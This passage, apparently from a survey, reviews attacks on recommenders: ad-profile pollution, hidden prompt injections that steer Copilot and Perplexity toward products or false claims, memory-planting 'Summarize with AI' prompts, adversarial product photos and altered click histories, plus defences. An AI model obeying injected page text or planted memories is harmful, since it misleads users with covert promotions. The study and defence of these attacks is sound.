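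The researchers tested this on DoubleClick, one of the largest exchanges. They used computers around the world to replay a week of browsing by 619 real people, rather than testing on live visitors. They replayed the browsing once with pollution and once without, and recorded the ads that DoubleClick delivered.

The effect depended on how the ads were targeted. In re-marketing, an advertiser shows ads to people who have already visited its site. On a test page with two ad spaces, a hidden visit to one re-marketing advertiser's site raised the share of re-marketing ads from 1.9% to an average of 56% (range 22% to 74%). Hidden visits to five advertisers raised it to 88%. Pollution had less effect on behavioural targeting, which relies on a person's general interests. It raised the intended category's share of ads by at most 12 percentage points.

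Meng and colleagues then estimated what the attack would earn on 19 live websites, none of which took part in the fraud. The replayed visitors went to the researchers' own pollution page straight after each of these sites. Estimated revenue rose by an average of 2.34% with behavioural pollution, 29.62% with re-marketing and 33.89% with both. The researchers based these estimates on ad categories and a price index published by Google, not on actual payments, so the estimates don't reflect price differences within a category.

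Individual sites also varied widely around these averages. Re-marketing pollution more than doubled the estimate for the sports site Bleacher Report but lowered it by 7% for The New Yorker. Behavioural pollution changed the estimate by less than 5% in either direction on almost 80% of the sites. Some sites seemed to have sold their ad space in advance or to accept only certain kinds of ad. Advertisers' rules also limited the attack. One campaign ran for only eight hours a day, and others might target only shoppers who had left items in a basket.

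### Altered pages in live AI search

An attacker can target an assistant that searches the web without involving the user's browser. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, set up 50 pages on their own domain for invented cameras, books and news stories. Some contained a prompt injection, which the researchers could hide from human readers in tiny white text. They then asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot and the search service Perplexity for recommendations.

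When Copilot compared two similar invented cameras, it was 2.5 times as likely to recommend the one whose page contained the injection. Without an injection it had recommended both every time, so the advantage came entirely from Copilot recommending the other one less often. In a test against real cameras from established brands, Copilot recommended the invented ones 34.0% of the time without an injection and 59.4% with one. The real cameras' rate was 57.9%.

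The product queries named either the researchers' domain or the invented cameras on it. Ordinary shoppers would not phrase a query this way, but Copilot would not have found the pages otherwise because they ranked too low. Nestaas and colleagues chose this set-up partly to keep invented products out of other people's search results. The 59.4% is therefore the rate once Copilot has found the page, and the share of real shoppers who would see the camera recommended could be far lower.

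An attacker might not need to rank very high, though. The researchers asked Copilot about popular topics and checked where the pages it read ranked in Bing's index. In half of the searches, at least one of those pages ranked below tenth place.

One of their tests did use an ordinary query, which asked about the researchers' laboratory without naming a site. The researchers had put an injection in a footnote on the laboratory's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It instructed the assistant to describe that page as the most reliable source about the laboratory. Across 30 trials with three different language models, Perplexity read the page 23 times and repeated the claim each time. Copilot gave an equivalent answer in all five trials. This query made the attack easier, because few pages match a laboratory's name and the GitHub page already ranked near the top.

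The injection can also be on a page unrelated to the product. On Copilot, such attacks worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for injections on the promoted page itself. However, they are harder for users to trace, because in 80% of the successful cases Copilot's answer didn't mention the page that held the injection.

The injection's wording also mattered. When it echoed the user's request for "the best camera", the attacker's camera was the only one in the answer 36% of the time, compared with at most 9% otherwise. A seller who writes a listing in the words shoppers use gets some of this advantage without hidden text, and search engines have long encouraged this practice.

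Sellers can end up worse off if they all use injections. When Nestaas and colleagues had Copilot and Perplexity choose among four products, adding an injection helped a seller whatever the others did. But once enough sellers had added one, the assistants recommended every product less often than when no seller had. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, running through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything after reading several injections.

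Pfrommer and colleagues also transferred a laboratory attack to Perplexity in 2024. More recent demonstrations have included less measurement. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain posted an article on his personal site calling himself the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the article took 20 minutes to write. Within a day, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews and OpenAI's ChatGPT were repeating the claim, while Claude was not. That speed suggests the claim reached them through web search rather than retraining, which would make this a test-time attack. As with the laboratory's name, there was almost nothing else on the web to compare with the claim.

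Shopping queries should be harder to manipulate because real products compete for the answer. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real ones. The article gives no success rate, so the trick may work nearly every time or may have worked once in fifty attempts.

### Abuse outside research

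The best-documented abuse targets the memory that some assistants keep about each user. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant a lasting preference. The companies put them behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also included whole passages of marketing copy.

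All 31 were real businesses, including health and finance sites and one security vendor. They needed little skill, because ready-made tools for building such buttons are freely available. The makers of these tools advertise them as a way to gain "presence in AI memory".

Microsoft calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning". It is a test-time attack in the sense used here, and the user can undo it by deleting the memory. It closely resembles the 2013 attack on YouTube, except that the victim has to click.

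Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure their effects. It notes that success varied by assistant and over time, and gives no figure for how often a planted memory changed a later recommendation. The count covers only links that appeared in email, so it doesn't show how common the buttons are on the web.

Scam shops are a second possible case, but the evidence of manipulation is much weaker. Origo's *Veszélyes webáruházakat ajánlhat a ChatGPT, a Gemini és a Perplexity* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Podqi, which sells brand protection, asked three assistants shopping questions about 151 brands. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, adds that 57% of the answers containing a risky site recommended shopping there, and only 9% warned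 against it.

These figures measure how often shoppers are exposed to bad sites, whatever the cause. Of the 718 web domains that Podqi flagged, 367 were inactive, according to Daily Pakistan's *Online Shopping through ChatGPT could lead Users to Scam Websites, study warns*. Assistants also presented regional shops for brands that had no official shop in that country. An assistant can make such mistakes without anyone trying to deceive it.

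The same doubt applies to an earlier case. The British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and fraudsters built copies of its website. The scam-checking service Ask Silver found cloned shops in ChatGPT's shopping results. Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* reports that researchers suspect fraudsters of flooding the web with false pages to reach language models. That is plausible, but a convincing copy of a well-known shop might appear in the results even if its makers meant to deceive only people.

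### How much weight live tests can bear

A live test includes everything the operator has built, such as spam filters and caches, some of which outsiders don't know about. For example, a 2013 test revealed that YouTube did not discard forged views, which a laboratory simulation could not have shown.

The operator's secrecy also makes the result hard to explain. If an attack fails, the search stage may have missed the page, a filter may have removed it or the language model may have ignored it. Nestaas and colleagues could partly tell these causes apart in the GitHub test by checking whether the assistant had read the page. They couldn't test proposed defences, because that would have required access to the systems.

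Chance is a bigger problem with assistants than it was with the older services. The marketing agency Fractl studied 11,573 AI answers and found that about half of the recommended brands changed when it asked the same question twice, according to ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones*. If a product is absent from one answer and present in the next, an edit made in between may therefore not be the cause. A sound test repeats the query many times with each version of the page. Another safeguard is to plant a detail that exists nowhere else. Germain's article included a made-up championship in South Dakota, so an assistant that repeated it must have drawn on his page, directly or through a copy.

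Ethical concerns also lead researchers to choose easy targets. They use fresh accounts, invented products and their own names because an attack on a busy shopping query could mislead customers and harm sellers. Live demonstrations therefore measure effects where there is little competition. The companies that Microsoft caught face plenty of competition, and nobody has measured their effects. Later researchers have mostly studied false histories on laboratory models, where they can see the scores without harming anyone.

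Services also change, and it is hard to find out which of the old attacks still work. Xing and colleagues called their attacks fragile and suggested two defences. A service could accept only requests that carry a token issued by its own pages, though it would then lose the activity it gathers from other sites. YouTube could also ignore a viewing that ended sooner than the video's length allowed, though attackers could respond by using very short seed videos. Neither Xing and colleagues nor Meng and colleagues report that any service adopted a defence, so the main reason to doubt that the attacks still work in their original form is their age.

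Nestaas and colleagues reported their attacks to the affected companies in March 2024, and Microsoft acknowledged the problem and began building further protections. In February 2026, Microsoft wrote that several previously reported behaviours could no longer be reproduced in Copilot. It didn't say which ones, so it is unclear whether they include the hidden-text attack on camera recommendations.

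## Laboratory attacks on item images

In a laboratory, researchers can hold a trained recommender fixed, change one product photo and record the new scores. Most of these experiments pair public records of Amazon purchases with the listing photos. The experiments differ mainly in how much the attacker knows about the model.

### From a photo to a score

Most visually aware recommenders use a ready-made encoder such as ResNet, a network that its makers trained to classify over a million ordinary photographs. It turns a product photo into a list of numbers called features, often 2,048 of them. The features describe the picture in general and say nothing about what shoppers like, so the recommender learns a matrix, E, that condenses them into a shorter list of perhaps 100 numbers. It also learns a list of visual tastes for each user. In VBPR, the model that adds an image score to an identifier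 score, user u's score for item i is

> s = bᵢ + γᵤ · γᵢ + θᵤ · (E fᵢ)

plus terms that don't affect the argument here. The first term, bᵢ, is the item's general appeal, and γᵤ · γᵢ is the product of the two identifier vectors. Only the last term depends on the photo. It multiplies the user's visual tastes, θᵤ, by the condensed features. Nobody has clicked on a new item yet, so the model has nothing from which to learn bᵢ and γᵢ, and the photo largely decides the score.

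The experiments include two other designs. DVBPR trains its own encoder together with the recommender and drops the identifier terms. AlexRank is simpler and ranks items by how closely their photos resemble those of the user's past items.

### One gradient step

Each number in a photo file is the brightness of one colour at one point, on a scale from 0 to 255. The gradient gives the slope of the score for each of these numbers. A white-box attacker computes it by backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, but adjusts the picture instead of the model's parameters.

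In *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, Cohen and colleagues write one step of the attack as

> new photo = old photo + ε · sign(∂s/∂p)

where p is the photo. Every number with a positive slope goes up by ε, and every number with a negative slope goes down by ε.

Such small changes matter because there are so many of them. A photo of 200 by 200 pixels contains 120,000 numbers. If changing any one of them by a single level moved the score by only 0.00001, changing them all in the direction that raises the score would add 1.2. Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by about 0.003, because the increases and decreases nearly cancel. In a real encoder, the numbers differ in how much they affect the score, and these effects shift as the picture changes, so the attacker recomputes them after each step.

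The perturbation budget can limit either the number of steps or the total change. Cohen and colleagues allowed 20 steps, each changing a pixel value by at most one level. They compared the altered images with the originals using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. SSIM averaged 0.942 after 20 steps and 0.914 after 30, by which point noise was visible in the white backgrounds common in product photos. *Adversarial Item Promotion* (Liu and Larson, 2021) instead capped the total change in each pixel value, with caps ranging from 4 to 32 levels.

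Two standard attacks appear repeatedly in this literature. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the whole budget in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and brings the result back within the budget whenever it exceeds it.

### Promoting new items

Liu and Larson chose new items because photos matter most for them. They removed 1,000 items from the training data and then introduced them one at a time. For each user, an ordinary recommender first picked 1,000 candidates. The researchers added the new item and one ordinary test item to this set, and a visually aware model ranked all 1,002.

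The experiments compared three attackers. The insider knows every user's learned tastes and changes the photo to raise the item's score across all users. The expert has only the image encoder and a popular "hook" item, and changes the photo until its features resemble the hook's. The third attacker has no technical knowledge and pastes a small picture of the hook into the photo. For example, a photo of shoes for sale might include a pair of jeans and a caption such as "match your jeans".

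The table gives the share of users whose top five recommendations included the new item, averaged over the 1,000 items, for men's clothing on Amazon. The attack could change each pixel by at most 32 levels.

| Attacker | AlexRank | VBPR | DVBPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.11% | 0.17% | 0.10% |
| Insider | 82.96% | 26.78% | 72.11% |
| Expert | 0.36% | 1.50% | 6.46% |
| Pasted hook | 0.17% | 0.27% | 1.81% |

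The insider's results are large, but Liu and Larson present them as an upper bound that few real attackers could reach. The expert is more realistic, at least against VBPR, which uses a public encoder. The expert raised the exposure rate there from 0.17% to 1.50%, or about 60 to about 510 of the 34,244 users. DVBPR's encoder is private to the operator, so the 6.46% appears to assume access that an ordinary seller wouldn't have. The pasted hook raised exposure on DVBPR from about 34 users to about 620 without any computation.

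The choice of hook made a large difference. On the second-hand clothing site Tradesy, the hook was a grey coat that the recommenders seldom ranked highly. Pasting it into a new item's photo roughly doubled the item's exposure under VBPR but reduced it under the other two models. The budget also mattered in a smaller test on 100 items of Amazon men's clothing, where the expert's attack on VBPR failed at a cap of 4 levels but worked from 8 upwards. In the same test on 100 Tradesy items, the attack failed at every cap tested.

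Earlier researchers tried to make the encoder mistake a photo for one from a more popular category, such as T-shirts. When Liu and Larson tested this approach, its largest gain in exposure was 1.83 percentage points, and in several cases exposure fell. A recommender doesn't rank by category label, so fooling the classifier helps only if it also happens to change the image's features in a way that raises the item's ranking.

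All these figures apply only if the new item reaches the final ranking. Liu and Larson argue that platforms deliberately insert new items so that the items can start collecting clicks. Their argument is reasonable for a platform with such a policy, but elsewhere the item would first have to be selected during candidate generation, which this experiment skips.

### Finding the direction from outside

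Cohen and colleagues proposed a way for a seller to get a useful gradient without seeing the recommender's parameters. Estimating a slope for every pixel takes tens of thousands of queries, which is impractical if each query means uploading a photo. In their method, the seller downloads the public encoder and computes exactly how the pixels affect the features, so only the effect of the features on the score is unknown.

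To estimate it, the seller uploads several slightly different versions of the photo. For version k, the encoder gives the change in features, Δfₖ, and the recommender reveals the change in score, Δsₖ. The seller then looks for a list of slopes, g, that satisfies

> Δfₖ · g = Δsₖ for every version k

With 2,048 features and only 32 versions, many lists fit, and the method takes the smallest. Using fewer versions worked better. With all 2,048 versions there is a single exact solution, but it fitted the quirks of those photos and the attack failed. Once the seller has g, they backpropagate it through the encoder to get slopes for the pixels.

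If the site shows only rankings, the seller can replace the score with 1 − r/N, where r is the item's rank and N is the size of the catalogue. This works because the versions of the image are so alike that their scores fall in a narrow range, and because taking the sign in the step formula removes the scale.

The researchers tested 100 random user-item pairs, using 20 steps with 32 versions per step. On clothing, the white-box attack on VBPR put the item in the user's top 20 in 91% of cases. The rate was 58% when the attacker saw scores, 53% with full rankings and 23% with only the top 1% of the ranking. On electronics, the white-box attack succeeded in 60% of cases, and the rate was 27% with either scores or full rankings. Oddly, it rose to 50% when the attacker saw only the top 1%. Images had improved the electronics recommender's accuracy by only 2%, so an input that adds little accuracy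 can still give an attacker a lot of influence over rankings.

These figures are for attacks on single users, in which the attacker knows a user's whole history and copies it into a new account. VBPR learns a taste vector for each user during training, so the copied account would be useful only after the operator next updates the model. When the attacker targeted the general population and could see only the top 1% of the ranking, the item reached about 1.6% of users.

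The main practical obstacle is the 640 uploads. A seller can use fewer, since 240 uploads (15 steps with 16 versions each) got an item into the top 20 about half the time, but a marketplace might well notice a listing whose photo changes 240 times.

Cohen and colleagues also tried replacing an item's photo with the photo of the most popular item in the same category. The item rose by thousands of places on average but almost never reached the top 20. Liu and Larson's pasted hook did better, perhaps because the item carrying it competed with about 1,000 candidates, whereas Cohen and colleagues' clothing catalogue had 455,412 items.

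### Less visible changes

By 2023 the main complaint about Liu and Larson's attack was that its photos looked damaged. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion*, addressed this with a method called IPDGI. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. The attack has four steps:

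1. Group the catalogue's photos by their features and pick the most popular item in the target's group. A shoe is then likely to imitate another shoe and needs less alteration than if it had to imitate jeans.
2. Compute a pixel change that brings the target's features closer to that item's.
3. Mix the change with random noise and add both to the photo.
4. Have the diffusion model remove the noise while steering it back towards the original photo. It cleans up the visible damage but keeps much of the useful change.

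Chen and colleagues trained three recommenders on clean images and then replaced the photos of unpopular items. They call the replacements "poisoned" images, but this is a test-time attack because the models' parameters stayed fixed. The attacker needs to know the encoder but nothing else about the model.

IPDGI's photos looked better than the earlier attack's. On a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, where lower is closer, IPDGI scored 14 on beauty products and the earlier attack scored 115. Part of this gap may come from their default caps on image changes, which were 16 levels for IPDGI and 32 for the earlier attack.

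The gains in exposure were small. In the best case, on beauty products with VBPR, the top-five rate rose from 0.95% to 1.49%, or by about 47 of 8,787 users, which Chen and colleagues describe as a 57% improvement. The same attack moved the top-20 rate from 6.70% to 6.74%. The starting rates are also puzzlingly high. In a catalogue of 1,480 items, the average item can be in the top 20 for only 1.35% of users, yet these supposedly unpopular items averaged 6.70% before the attack. Either they already ranked unusually well or the measure isn't a plain share of users.

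Liu and Larson's attack had almost no effect on exposure in the same test and sometimes lowered it. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the attack's use of a single popular item as the reference for every target. The test set-up probably contributed too. The targets already had some interactions, so part of their VBPR score came from identifier terms that no photo can change, and they had to compete with the whole catalogue.

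Later attacks have built on these methods. *AUV-Fusion* (2025) combines image changes with user interactions. *SC-DAG* (2025), another diffusion attack, criticises earlier attacks for poor control over pixel changes and for imitating items that don't match the target in meaning. *Beyond Covers and Titles* (2026) proposes a more robust way of ranking new items as a defence.

### Attacking image and text features together

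Many current recommenders read an item's text as well as its photo, which gives an attacker two inputs to change at once. Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Band Together*, study this case, mainly in order to build a defence called UAT-MC. Their attacker is white-box and tries to maximise

> the average over users of σ(yᵤ,ᵢ − yᵤ,ₖ)

Here yᵤ,ᵢ is the target's score with user u, and yᵤ,ₖ is the score of the K-th item, the last on that user's list. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1 and gives 0.5 when the two scores are equal. If the K-th item scores 2.0, a target scoring 1.0 contributes 0.27, one scoring 1.9 contributes 0.48 and one scoring 3.0 contributes 0.73.

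This objective is closer to what a seller wants than a high average score. The curve is steepest at a tie, so users for whom the target is just outside the list have the most influence on the next step. A user for whom it trails by 5 points has less than 3% as much influence. Liu and Larson's insider, by contrast, added up the VBPR scores of all users, including those who would never see the item. Cohen and colleagues had found by trial and error that a similar focus helped. Their attack on the general population failed when it went through sample users one by one, but worked when it concentrated on those who already ranked the item fairly high.

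The attack changes the item's image and text embeddings, each by up to 10% of its length. Xian and colleagues found little overlap between the users who contributed most to the image gradient and those who contributed most to the text gradient, so the two changes may appeal to different audiences. To address this, they added a term to the objective that encourages the two gradients to point in the same direction.

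This coordination barely strengthened the attack. On Amazon baby products with VBPR, it raised the exposure rate in top-50 lists from 4.11% to 4.14%, about six more users out of 19,445. It was mainly useful for training the defence.

### Robustness against accuracy

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns. An ordinary recommender of this type trains on pairs, each made up of an item that the user chose and one that they didn't, and its loss falls as the chosen item's score pulls ahead. UAT-MC starts from a trained recommender and repeats two steps:

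1. Find the change to both items' image and text embeddings that increases the loss most, within the budget and with the two gradients coordinated.
2. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the original pair and on the altered pair together.

The operator can't know in advance which item a seller will promote, so the method treats every item as a possible target.

Xian and colleagues tested it on 100 items with five interactions each, attacking one item at a time. They used VBPR and MMGCN, which passes image and text information along a graph of users and items. The table shows average exposure in top-50 lists under their strongest attack, PGD with coordinated gradients. The last column gives the relative fall in recall without an attack, where recall is the share of users whose hidden test item appears in their top ten.

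| Data and model | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, with UAT-MC | Recall lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baby, VBPR | 0.667% | 4.143% | 1.544% | 5% |
| Baby, MMGCN | 0.622% | 3.421% | 0.520% | 17% |
| Sports, VBPR | 0.025% | 7.279% | 0.026% | 13% |
| Sports, MMGCN | 0.024% | 0.581% | 0.041% | 18% |
| Clothing, VBPR | 0.036% | 1.438% | 0.038% | 13% |
| Clothing, MMGCN | 0.014% | 9.134% | 0.032% | 8% |

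With the defence, exposure stayed close to or below normal in three of the six cases. For MMGCN on sports goods, it was still about 70% above normal. It more than doubled for VBPR on baby products and for MMGCN on clothing, though on clothing it rose from about 6 to about 13 of 39,387 users. The defence needed coordination during training to work for VBPR on clothing, where exposure reached 0.312% without it. For MMGCN on baby products, coordination made no useful difference.

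Xian and colleagues call the defence's loss of accuracy acceptable, but a shop's operator might disagree. For VBPR on sports goods, the defence lowered recall from 5.86% to 5.08%, so about 280 fewer of the 35,598 users would find the right item in their top ten. Without the defence, the attack put one unwanted item into the top 50 of about 2,600 users. The defence lowers accuracy even when nobody attacks, so whether it is worth using depends on how many sellers would try the attack and how many would succeed.

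The extent of the protection is also uncertain. The training budgets and the attacks both went up to 10%. Xian and colleagues explain that the training works partly by disrupting the local gradients that attackers follow. An attacker might get around this by designing the change on an undefended surrogate and transferring it to the defended model. Running FGSM and PGD on the defended model wouldn't reveal this weakness.

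Results for AMR, an older form of adversarial training, give reason for caution. AMR trains VBPR against changes made inside the model, but Liu and Larson attacked it by changing image pixels. On men's clothing, their insider attack reached 74.8% of users' top fives under AMR, compared with 26.8% under plain VBPR. Their expert attack also did slightly better against AMR. UAT-MC uses a different procedure and may do better, but Xian and colleagues' main tests don't include altered photo files.

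### Could a seller produce the same change?

Xian and colleagues add their changes directly to embeddings that other researchers had computed and published, without altering any photo or text. A seller controls only the photo and description files, so they could carry out this attack only if there were a photo and a description that the encoders turned into the altered embeddings.

An attacker could plausibly change the item's photo to produce the altered embedding. Liu and Larson's expert attacker searches for a pixel change that moves a photo's features towards those of a hook item, and the altered embedding could replace the hook item's features as the target. Their program also rounds the result to whole brightness levels so it can be saved as an ordinary image file. The search may still fall short of the target if the budget is tight.

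Text is harder to adjust than an image. An attacker can change pixels by tiny amounts but can only add, remove or replace whole words, so the possible descriptions have scattered embeddings, and none may be close to the one the attacker wants. The description also has to make sense to shoppers. Changing both the text and image embeddings as planned would therefore be harder than changing the image embedding alone.

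To carry out the attack, the seller would also need the model's gradients and the scores of individual users, which only an insider has. Xian and colleagues chose this setting because training a model against the worst case should also protect it from weaker attackers.

In another respect, though, their attacker is too restricted, because a real seller need not stay within 10% of the original embedding. A photo from a new angle, or with a popular item in the frame, could move the features much further. The exposure rates in the table therefore don't show what sellers could achieve, and a model that withstands 10% changes may still respond strongly to a new photo.

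### Filters, compression and stored features

An operator can also try to clean photos before the recommender processes them, which avoids retraining it. *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) places two networks in front of VBPR. One reconstructs a clean version of each photo using a vision transformer, which takes in the whole image at once, on the reasoning that adversarial changes are local. The other detects altered photos. It is trained on sets of clean, altered and reconstructed images to draw the reconstructed ones towards the clean ones and away from the altered ones.

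Yin and colleagues report that the system restores recommendation quality and detects altered photos with high accuracy on two Amazon fashion datasets. Their attacker wants to make recommendations worse in general, so the results apply only indirectly to a seller promoting one item. They list FGSM and PGD as the attacks they tested, but not an attacker who knows about the filter and designs photos to get past it.

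That omission matters because, as Liu and Larson point out, an attacker who knows the details of a detector can add it to the attack's objective and search for a photo that both raises the item's score and passes inspection. They also doubt that any detector could catch a pasted or naturally posed hook item, since the photo is genuine and honest sellers take similar ones.

Compression is a filter that needs less computation, and many sites compress photos anyway. Liu and Larson tested JPEG compression at five strengths and also reduced the number of brightness levels, to find the point at which a new item's exposure fell back to normal. The insider's attack still worked at every strength in all but one combination of model, dataset and method. The expert's attack was easier to undo, but not in every case. Strong compression also destroys the product detail that the recommender needs, and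 the operator would have to apply it to every photo.

These experiments did not test resizing, which marketplaces commonly do to make thumbnails. Shrinking a photo averages neighbouring pixels and would probably weaken a fine pattern, but a seller who knows the final size could design the pattern for that size.

Storing features would only delay the expert's attack and IPDGI until the operator's next encoding, because each needs a single upload. It would hinder the black-box attack more, because that attack needs a new score after every upload. With one encoding a day, its 640 uploads would take 21 months on a single listing.

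Liu and Larson suggest preventing sellers from changing a photo once the item starts to attract clicks. This would block repeated uploads on established listings, but would somewhat inconvenience honest sellers who want a better picture. It wouldn't stop someone from uploading an altered photo, prepared in advance, with a new listing, which is when the recommender depends on the photo most.

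## Laboratory attacks on a user's interaction history

A sequential recommender such as SASRec looks up a learned vector for each item in the user's history, combines these into one vector for the whole sequence, and scores candidate items against that vector. Unlike VBPR, it has no stored vector of each user's tastes to keep the ranking stable, so two false clicks can change the recommendations at the next request.

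Choosing the false clicks is harder than altering a photo because the attacker can change only whole entries, as with the words of a description. No item lies halfway between a shampoo and a lipstick. Trying every combination soon becomes impossible, since a catalogue of 3,416 films allows about 12 million ordered pairs and about 2 × 10³⁵ sequences of ten.

Attackers therefore use gradients as a rough guide. The model turns each item number into a vector, and vectors can change gradually. The attacker takes the same signed step as in the image attacks, but applies it to an entry's vector e and aims to lower a loss L, which falls as the target becomes more likely:

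> e′ = e − ε · sign(∂L/∂e)

Probably no real item has exactly the vector e′, so the attacker picks the item whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to e′.

That item may not be the best one. Suppose an entry has the vector (0.3, −0.2) and the slopes of the loss are 0.05 and −0.4. With ε = 1, the formula gives (−0.7, 0.8). Item A, at (−0.6, 0.7), points in almost exactly that direction, much more closely than item B, at (0.1, 0.9). But the formula uses only the signs of the slopes, which discards the fact that the second slope is eight times as steep as the first. When the full slopes are used, the estimated drop in loss is 0.405 for switching to A and 0.45 for switching to B. Even these estimates are unreliable, because slopes approximate the effect of small changes, and swapping one item for another is a large change.

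### Copying a recommender by querying it

To get gradients without the model's parameters, Yue, He and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*, train a surrogate to copy the recommender's answers. They need no real user data, because the recommender's own suggestions supply plausible histories:

1. Start a history with a random item and ask the recommender for its top 100.
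2. Draw one item from that list, add it to the history and ask again.
3. Continue until the history is full, saving every list.
4. Train the surrogate to reproduce the lists.

The training loss has two parts. If sᵢ is the surrogate's score for the i-th item on a saved list, and r is its score for an item drawn at random from the catalogue, the loss is

> average of max(0, sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ + λ₁) + average of max(0, r − sᵢ + λ₂)

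The first part penalises the surrogate unless it scores each item at least λ₁ higher than the next one. With λ₁ = 0.75, scores of 3.0 and 2.0 add no penalty, but scores of 3.0 and 2.8 add 0.55. The second part keeps the scores of random items below those of the listed ones.

Yue and colleagues tried this on film ratings from MovieLens (the ML-1M dataset, with 6,040 users), data from the games shop Steam, and Amazon data on beauty products. They copied three recommenders: SASRec and BERT4Rec, which are both transformers, and NARM, a recurrent network that reads the history one item at a time. They limited the attack to 5,000 queries, but counted each whole history as one query. If each entry in a history requires one recommendation list, copying a film recommender takes about a million lists, and copying a games or beauty recommender takes about 250,000. On a service that personalises only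 for account holders, the attacker would also need 5,000 fresh histories. The researchers argue that these histories are hard to detect because they resemble normal browsing, but didn't test a detector.

The quality of the copies varied. NARM and its surrogate shared an average of 7.5 of their top ten films, while BERT4Rec and its surrogate shared only 2.9 of their top ten beauty products. The average over all nine combinations was 5.7, compared with 4.5 when the researchers filled the histories with random items. Yet most surrogates trained on random histories predicted real users' next choices nearly as well as the original models did. The researchers attribute this to the surrogates having learned what tends to follow the last click, which suggests that a single recent entry can matter a lot.

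The attacker doesn't have to know the model's type either. NARM surrogates copied the original models best, sharing about six of their top ten items on average across the three types of original. *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) cites later extraction methods that start from a few real examples or use a large language model.

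### Appending items to a history

Using the surrogate, the attacker can add items to the end of a real user's history. The attack first adds the target as a placeholder, takes the gradient step and finds the ten real items closest to the result. It tries all ten on the surrogate and keeps the one that gives the target the highest score, which partly makes up for the crude step. It then repeats this for the next entry. Yue and colleagues added ten entries to film histories, which averaged 166 entries, and two to game and beauty-product histories, which averaged 13 and nine respectively. The recommender's parameters stayed fixed, so this is a test-time attack.

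One of the baselines for the 2021 gradient-guided attack was SimAlter, a simpler method that alternates the target with items similar to it. The gradient-guided attack beat SimAlter on all three datasets, though later papers often treat SimAlter as the 2021 attack.

The same paper includes a poisoning attack in which fake users alternate the target with items that the surrogate scores as unlikely to go with it, so the retrained model learns to recommend the target after almost anything. The attack used one fake user for every 100 real ones.

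The table shows the target's NDCG in top-ten lists, averaged over the three recommenders. A value of 1 means the target ranked first for every user. "Popular" targets come from the most popular fifth of the catalogue and "unpopular" ones from the least popular fifth.

| Data and target | No attack | Items appended, model fixed | Fake users, model retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Films, popular | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.26 |
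| Films, middle | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Films, unpopular | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Games, popular | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Games, middle | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Games, unpopular | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Beauty, popular | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Beauty, middle | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Beauty, unpopular | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

The test-time attack had the larger average effect in every row, but it failed in some cases. For unpopular beauty products, it reached 0.56 on SASRec but 0.01 or less on the other two models, where poisoning did better. Part of the problem on the sparser datasets was that the surrogates were poor copies of the original models. For films, an attack on NARM designed using the surrogate had 95% of the effect of one designed using the original model's parameters, but for beauty products it had only 56%.

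The comparison also favours the test-time attack because the attacker reads each user's history, tailors the new entries to that user and promotes one target at a time, while the poisoner's fake users have to promote 25 targets at once. The test-time attack also needs far more forged activity than poisoning to reach every user. On the film data, it added 60,400 entries to 6,040 real histories, whereas the poisoner needed 60 fake accounts with up to 200 entries each.

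To save time, the researchers ranked the target against 100 randomly chosen items instead of the whole catalogue, so none of these figures is an exposure rate in the sense used so far. The beauty catalogue has 54,542 items, and a product ranked about 4,900th would make the top ten of such a sample more than half the time, although no shopper would scroll down that far. A high NDCG, such as the 0.98 for popular films, is stronger evidence because the target must have beaten nearly all the sampled items for nearly every user, but it doesn't guarantee a place in the top ten of the whole catalogue.

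The attack could also fail on services that hide what a user has already seen, as YouTube did in 2013. It is allowed to include the target among the items it appends, as long as the target doesn't appear twice in a row, and such a service would then hide the target instead of recommending it.

### Replacing one entry

Yue, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Substitution-Based Profile Pollution Attacks on Sequential Recommenders*, studied a smaller change, in which the attacker overwrites one entry in each history, or two in ML-1M. The attack computes the gradient for every entry and picks the entry with the steepest one, since a change there should move the prediction most. It then takes the same kind of step and substitutes the nearest real item that has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original, so that the change doesn't stand out.

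The researchers made this attacker white-box, partly to give the defences a hard test. They added a fourth model, Locker, and brought the number of datasets to five by adding the larger ML-20M set of film ratings and listening records from LastFM. The attacker again altered the histories while the model's parameters stayed fixed.

The table shows the results for SASRec, with 15 targets of varying popularity. The first two columns give the share of users for whom the target reached the top ten. The last three give the rise in percentage points, first without a defence and then with each of the paper's two proposed defences.

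| Data | Before | After | Rise | Rise, random mixtures | Rise, worst-case mixtures |
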